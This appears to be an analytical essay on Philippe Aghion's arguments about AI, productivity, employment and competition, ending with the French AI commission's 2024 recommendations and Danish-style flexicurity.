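Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in November 2025, found that American labour productivity had grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 than from 2015 to 2019. This matches Aghion and Bunel's forecast, but the recovery from the pandemic and other changes in the same period could also have affected productivity.

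Other evidence looks weaker. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) reports that labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but by only 0.2% over the year on a measure that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. *The AI Moment?* (Daly, 2026), published in February by the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, concludes that most economy-wide studies find limited evidence of an AI effect. Daly gives the example of financial firms that save time and money by using AI for some steps in handling loan applications, which she likens to installing an electric motor and leaving the factory floor as it was.

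Surveys of firms also show little effect so far. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four rich countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of firms used AI, and more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years.

AI already shows up more clearly in investment. INSEE (2026), the French statistical office, estimates that computer equipment and software contributed 0.6 percentage points to American growth in 2025, up from 0.1 in 2023. This mostly reflects spending on building AI rather than gains from using it. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* that AI is already raising measured productivity. They attribute half of American labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024 to software and software research, although much of that software had nothing to do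 with generative AI.

These data are not yet enough to tell whether Acemoglu's or Aghion's estimate is closer. An effect of 0.07 points would be too small to detect, and normal year-to-year variation could easily mask one of 0.68, particularly if firms have only begun to reorganise.

### From productivity to jobs

Aghion and Bunel's forecast implies, though they do not say so, that after ten years firms could make today's output with about 12% less labour (the product of E, P and C). With Acemoglu's inputs, the reduction is about 1%. Employment would fall unless people bought correspondingly more or new kinds of work appeared.

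Aghion expects firms that automate to need more staff, because they can charge less or offer better quality and demand will grow enough in response. He first tested this on machinery, with Céline Antonin, Bunel and Xavier Jaravel of the London School of Economics, using data on French manufacturing from 1994 to 2015. They followed plants and firms before and after they automated and compared them with similar ones that had not. A 1% increase in automation raised employment by 0.28% and sales by 0.37%, and lowered prices by 0.05%. Employment rose even among unskilled industrial workers.

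The evidence on AI is thinner. In *Philippe Aghion and colleagues see great potential for AI to boost productivity*, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel describe a study of French firms between 2018 and 2020. Employment and sales rose at firms that adopted AI, and demand for labour increased even in accounting, telemarketing and secretarial work. Employment effects depended more on how firms used AI than on the occupation. Firms that used AI for digital security added jobs, while AI in administrative processes had small negative effects. Aghion also reports that a similar comparison in Denmark found a positive effect on employment.

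These firms adopted AI before ChatGPT existed, so the French study provides little evidence about the effects of systems that can write and program. Adopters were also already much larger and more productive than other firms. Comparing each firm's growth before and after adoption removes differences that stay constant, but it does not correct for cases where a firm adopts AI because it has just won new customers and would have hired anyway.

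Even if AI did cause these firms to grow, total employment in the economy could still fall. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people and each sell 100 units. One adopts AI, makes 25% more per worker and captures 70% of an unchanged market of 200 units. It now needs 112 workers and its rival needs 60. A researcher comparing the two firms would find that AI adoption is associated with higher employment, even though the total has fallen from 200 to 172. The market would have to grow by about 16% to keep all 200 people employed.

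Aghion and his co-authors partly accept this. They write that the main risk for workers is losing out to workers at other firms that use AI, and conclude that a country that slows adoption will lose jobs to foreign competitors. Their machinery study supports that conclusion, because employment rose across whole industries only where French firms faced international competition. But it also suggests that some of the jobs gained in France were lost in other countries, so the case for faster adoption in France may not apply to the world as a whole.

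### Young workers

Total employment can also hide a change in who gets hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied the payroll records of millions of American workers. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

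Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring began at about the same time. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firms, which removes the effect of shocks that hit everyone at a firm equally. But a firm short of money may cut its junior posts first. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found almost no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. An average over all ages could still hide losses among new entrants.

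Aghion's answer to fears about junior staff draws on Brynjolfsson's earlier work. In the customer service study, productivity rose most among the least experienced agents, by about 35%, because the AI passed on the best agents' methods. Aghion takes this as a sign that AI can reduce inequality at work. But if the number of queries stayed fixed, a call centre would need about a quarter fewer beginners to handle their share, so the same gain could mean fewer jobs for them. His French evidence can't settle whether this happens, since a firm can expand while recruiting fewer graduates.

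Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), economists at Anthropic's research institute and several universities, model how far job losses could go if AI spreads faster. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* assumes that displaced workers must look for jobs in other occupations. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. These scenarios are not predictions, but the extreme one shows that very fast growth and heavy job losses could occur together.

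In Barcelona in 2026, Aghion said that automation had destroyed jobs but that AI's effect on total employment was already "slightly positive", and he expected AI to create many more jobs. In DW's *AI* (2026), he said, "There will be job destruction. And there will be job creation." He added that countries with poor social security and education risked a long period of populism. By November he was urging the European Union to strengthen protection for workers facing disruption, according to Euronews' *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (2026).

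## Competition, incentives to innovate and the French AI commission

Aghion's optimism about growth and jobs depends on firms continuing to innovate. AI could weaken their incentive to do so, either by making inventions obsolete too quickly or by helping today's leading firms keep newcomers out. He explored rapid obsolescence in the appendix to the 2017 paper. Since then he has warned much more often about the power of leading firms.

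### Could faster discovery end growth?

The appendix extends the 1992 model by splitting each innovation into two stages. First, a new general-purpose technology arrives, one that spreads through most sectors and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. These technologies arrive at an average rate μ without anyone looking for them. Researchers must then invent a product that uses the technology, which they do at rate λn, where n is again the amount of labour in research.

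AI raises μ. Aghion and colleagues conclude that as μ grows without limit, creative destruction becomes so fast that people give up research and growth falls to zero, but this does not follow from their equations.

While a new technology is waiting for a product, people divide their time between research and production, at a wage ω₁. Once somebody has invented the product, everyone works in production until the next technology arrives, at a wage ω₂. Research pays as well as production when

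ω₁ = λγ[π(ω₂) + μπ(ω₁)/(r + λn)]/(r + μ).

The first term in the square brackets comes from the profit an inventor earns before the next technology arrives. The second comes from the profit she earns afterwards, while others are still working on a product to replace hers. As μ grows, the first term's contribution shrinks to nothing, but μ/(r + μ) approaches one. That leaves

ω₁ = λγπ(ω₁)/(r + λn),

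which is the condition for research in the 1992 model. A new technology does not hurt the incumbent by itself, because she keeps selling until somebody invents the next product, and that takes human research.

The numbers from the 1992 example (α = 1/2, L = 1, λ = 1, γ = 1.2 and r = 0.05) show what happens along the way. With them the condition becomes

1/√(1 − n) = 1.2[1 + μ√(1 − n)/(0.05 + n)]/(0.05 + μ),

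which a reader can solve for n by trial and error. Growth is then ln γ × μλn/(μ + λn).

| Arrival rate μ | Labour in research while a technology awaits a product | Share of time spent in that phase | Growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 9% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 58% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 54% | 95% | 9.4% |
| No limit | 52% | 100% | 9.5% |

Faster arrival discourages research in each waiting phase, as Aghion and colleagues expected. But the economy also spends more time in that phase, so research averaged over the whole cycle rises from 9% of labour to 52%, and growth rises with it. The published chapter repeats the original conclusion. Charles Jones corrects errors elsewhere in the annotated copy but leaves unchanged the claim that research falls to zero.

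The conclusion would hold if each new technology ended the incumbent's profit at once, for instance because customers stopped buying as soon as they knew something better was coming. The second term in the brackets would then disappear. If the other equations stayed the same, research would stop when μ exceeded 1.15, because 1.2/(0.05 + μ) would fall below one.

Aghion and his co-authors qualified their conclusion in two ways. First, if machines could also invent the products, growth would not fade and could explode. Second, if raising μ costs money, nobody would pay to raise it while the human research that makes new technologies useful was disappearing, so μ would stop rising before growth ended. They added in a footnote that very advanced AI might make the cost negligible.

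The paper's main text raises a more likely problem, that AI could make products easier to copy. In the 2005 model of competition, easier copying (a higher h) reduces research by firms that are level with each other, since a rival soon matches any lead. It also helps laggards catch up, so it can raise or lower innovation overall.

### The slowdown after the IT boom

Aghion argues that leading firms in the American economy have become too hard to displace since the 1990s. Information technology raised productivity growth from 1996 to 2005, and "superstar" firms such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart grew quickly. According to 陈's report on Aghion's Shanghai speech, industries became more concentrated, fewer new firms entered from about 2000, and productivity growth then fell. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, Aghion says that the average mark-up of price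 over cost rose mainly because firms with high mark-ups gained market share, rather than because every firm became more profitable.

In his prize lecture, Aghion cited two models of this slowdown. In the one he built with Antonin Bergeaud, Timo Boppart, Peter Klenow and Huiyu Li, information technology makes it cheaper to run a business in many markets at once, so the most efficient firms expand and growth rises for a while. Eventually those firms compete with one another in most markets, so entering another market brings less profit and innovation slows.

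Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates built the other model, in which each industry has a leader and a follower. They matched it to American data on entry, mark-ups and concentration, and found that the most important change was a slower spread of knowledge from leaders to followers. Followers fell further behind and leaders became more entrenched.

The French government's AI commission, which Aghion co-chaired, gave a simpler explanation in *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024). It blamed lax competition policy, which let the digital giants take control of whole sectors and discourage new firms. This fits the model of Akcigit and Ates better than Aghion's own. In his model, growth slows partly because efficient firms compete with one another more, which stricter merger control would not obviously fix.

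Productivity growth would have slowed somewhat after 2005 anyway, once most firms had adopted computers. Market power is needed mainly to explain why growth fell to half its rate before the boom.

That difference has other possible explanations. Ideas may have become harder to find. Official statistics may miss the benefits of free digital services, although Chad Syverson found in 2017 that the slowdown was no larger in countries that used more digital technology. The fall in entry may also have other causes. America's start-up rate had been declining since about 1980, and several economists attribute much of that decline to slower labour force growth. But Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues found that entry in high technology fell only after 2000, which fits Aghion's timing. Market power probably contributed to the slowdown, but nobody has established how much.

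### Concentration in the AI industry

Aghion fears that AI will repeat this pattern, and sooner. The digital giants were young when the internet spread, but they are already dominant as AI begins to spread. The commission reported that one company held 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud computing in 2021.

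The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened its own inquiry into generative AI in February 2024. Its *Avis n° 24-A-05* (2024) warned that developers depended on CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. A rival chip maker has to persuade customers to change their software as well as their hardware.

The market for AI models is more open. By 2026 several American companies were competing at the frontier, and Chinese firms were releasing strong models that anyone could download and run. France has Mistral, which Arthur Mensch and two colleagues founded in 2023 and which also publishes models openly. Mensch appeared before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence in May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Isabelle Rauch, the vice-chair presiding, called Mistral an exception in the field. Prices have also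 fallen sharply. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as capable as the first version of ChatGPT fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

But an open model needs chips and data centres as much as a closed one does, so competition among models can leave the profits of chip and cloud companies untouched. Prices would have fallen even with fewer competitors, because hardware and software improved. The most successful newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, took large investments from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The commission warned that such funding could amount to a form of control.

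Aghion's warning therefore applies much more strongly to chips and cloud computing than to models. Model developers may face the reverse problem. A company whose model is overtaken within months has little time to recover the cost of training it, which weakens its incentive to develop the next one.

### The French AI commission

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up the commission on 19 September 2023 and gave it six months to propose changes to France's AI strategy, as she announced in Hôtel de Matignon's *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l’intelligence* (2023). Aghion co-chaired it with Anne Bouverot, chair of the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading Paris university. Simon Bunel was one of its rapporteurs, and the commission compared AI with electricity and computers, as his 2024 paper with Aghion did. It forecast that AI would add €250–420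 billion to France's annual GDP after ten years.

In March 2024 the commission made 25 recommendations, costing €27 billion over five years, or about 0.3% of public spending. The table lists the largest items and some smaller ones.

| Proposal | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| A European industry for AI chips | €7.7 billion |
| Digital technology and AI in public services | €5.5 billion |
| Investment in digital companies and business transformation | €3.6 billion |
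| Health data and AI in care | €3 billion |
| Encouraging firms to use AI, preferably European | €2.6 billion |
| AI in higher education and schools' preparation for it | €1.2 billion |
| Computing centres | €1 billion |
| Continuing training for workers | €200 million |
| Testing of AI systems | €15 million |

The commission also proposed a €10 billion investment fund combining corporate and public money, and easier access to health data for research. On competition, it wanted the European Union to extend the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant online platforms, to cover AI more fully. It also wanted regulators to consider which firms could enter or dominate a market in the future, not only current market shares. This second idea comes directly from Aghion's theory, in which a monopoly does little harm if another firm can soon displace it.

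The spending fits the theory less well. Money for chips and a preference for European products could create protected national champions, and such firms held back South Korea once it approached the technological frontier. The €250–420 billion forecast covers AI's whole effect on France, so it does not establish that the €27 billion would be well spent.

The commission expected AI to raise overall employment, although some occupations would shrink or disappear. It relied on French data on firms and an International Labour Organization study, which estimated that AI could assist workers in 13.4% of the world's jobs and replace them in 5.1%. The commission admitted that such studies leave out new kinds of work and depend on someone's judgement of what AI can do. That judgement dates from 2023, when AI systems could do far less than they can now. The commission also acknowledged a study in which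 American freelancers lost work and income after ChatGPT appeared. Yet it set aside less than 1% of its budget for continuing training.

The commission was more dismissive of severe risks. It wrote that "today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity" and that such fears should not dominate policy. It discussed the 2023 statement by AI experts that preventing human extinction should be a global priority, but instead cited an open letter calling for a pause. It still recommended that France learn to evaluate the most advanced systems and called for a World AI Organization to set binding standards.

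The commission saw no sign that generative AI made biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did, citing an experiment by the research organisation RAND on models of that time. That judgement now looks outdated. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons. This risk also complicates the commission's support for open models, which help newcomers compete. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer can't withdraw it.

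The commission's membership drew criticism because several of the fifteen members had a stake in the outcome. Mensch ran Mistral, Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and Joëlle Barral was a scientific director at Google. The most contentious member was Cédric O, a former digital minister. The prime minister's office introduced him as a consultant without mentioning that he advised Mistral and held shares in it. Mistral stood to gain from public investment and a preference for European AI, and both Mistral and Meta stood to gain from support for open models.

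The commission's members served in a personal capacity and also included a trade unionist and independent researchers. The proposals on competition went against the interests of Google and Meta. Few people outside such companies had built large models, so the commission would have lost expertise by excluding their staff. Even so, under Aghion's own theory, successful firms will use their position to shape the rules.

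### What France has carried out

France had had an AI policy for more than five years when the commission reported. It invested over €2.5 billion in AI between 2018 and February 2025, according to the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron announced a new phase of the policy that month at an international AI summit in Paris, for which Bouverot was his special envoy.

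Several of the commission's proposals have led to similar measures, though the World AI Organization it proposed does not exist. The public investment bank Bpifrance said it would put up to €10 billion into AI by 2029. France created a national institute to evaluate AI systems. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest led by Martin Tisné, another member of the commission. It started with $400 million and aimed for $2.5 billion over five years, close to the €500 million a year the commission had wanted.

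Macron also announced €109 billion of investment at the summit, but most of it was private money for data centres and does not replace the public programme. In a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, Valentin contrasted that figure with the findings of the national auditors, the Cour des comptes. Their report, *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), credited the strategy with real successes but called for a wider scope. The strategy's first phase had covered only part of what a 2018 report had recommended.

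Adoption has been slower than investment. *Osez l'IA*, the government's plan for spreading AI among firms, reports that many did not see what AI could do for them or know where to begin. It relies on local "AI ambassadors" to advise them. In the civil service, Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026) found that official use was recent and uneven, while up to 40% of staff may be using AI tools without authorisation. This gap is significant because public services were the commission's second-largest item of spending.

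### Competition, education and flexicurity

Aghion told the Shanghai conference that AI needs suitable competition policy to achieve its potential for growth, and good education and protection for workers to achieve its potential for jobs, according to 紫牛新闻's *诺奖得主阿吉翁外滩演讲：AI有望使生产率增速每年提高1.08个百分点，超过IT革命* (2026).

Aghion has become more cautious about AI in schools than the commission, which wanted to trial it on a large scale. He now wants pupils to do part of their learning without AI, so that they can read, calculate and think for themselves. He warned that otherwise a whole generation may be unable to do arithmetic or concentrate on a text. He also wants schools to give more value to manual and social skills and to teach people how to learn, since they will have to change jobs more often.

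Aghion recommends Denmark's "flexicurity" system for workers. INSEAD Knowledge reports that Danes receive up to 90% of their pay for two years while they retrain. Aghion cites research by INSEAD economist Alexandra Roulet finding that losing a job when a firm closes does not damage Danes' health or raise their risk of death. He contrasts this with the United States, where a weaker safety net has accompanied rising deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol. The system suits his theory because it protects people while still letting innovation displace firms and jobs.

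Denmark's system may be hard to copy. Its unemployment benefit replaces 90% of pay only up to a ceiling, so people on middle incomes receive a much smaller share. The system also depends on strong unions that accept easy dismissal and on heavy spending on retraining. A government that made firing easier but postponed the rest would leave workers worse off.

Retraining also works only if there are other jobs to move into. Danish workers have usually lost jobs in one firm or industry while others were hiring, but AI could affect many office occupations at once. If all workers earned the same and a tenth of them lost their jobs and drew 90% of their former pay, supporting them would take 10% of the wages of those still employed. Faster growth could cover that cost, but only if the government taxed the income that had moved from workers to owners of capital.

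Aghion's critics on the left disagree with him most about tax. *Philippe Aghion, lanceur d’idées pour la présidentielle*, a July 2026 article by Bernard Marx in Regards, discusses his wider economic programme. Marx criticises Aghion for defending France's business-friendly tax cuts, which Marx blames for larger deficits, and for rejecting the economist Gabriel Zucman's proposal for a minimum tax on the very rich. Aghion worries that high taxes discourage innovators, which is consistent with a theory in which people innovate for profit. But if AI moves a large share of income to capital, a Danish-style safety net will be difficult to finance without taxing some of that income.
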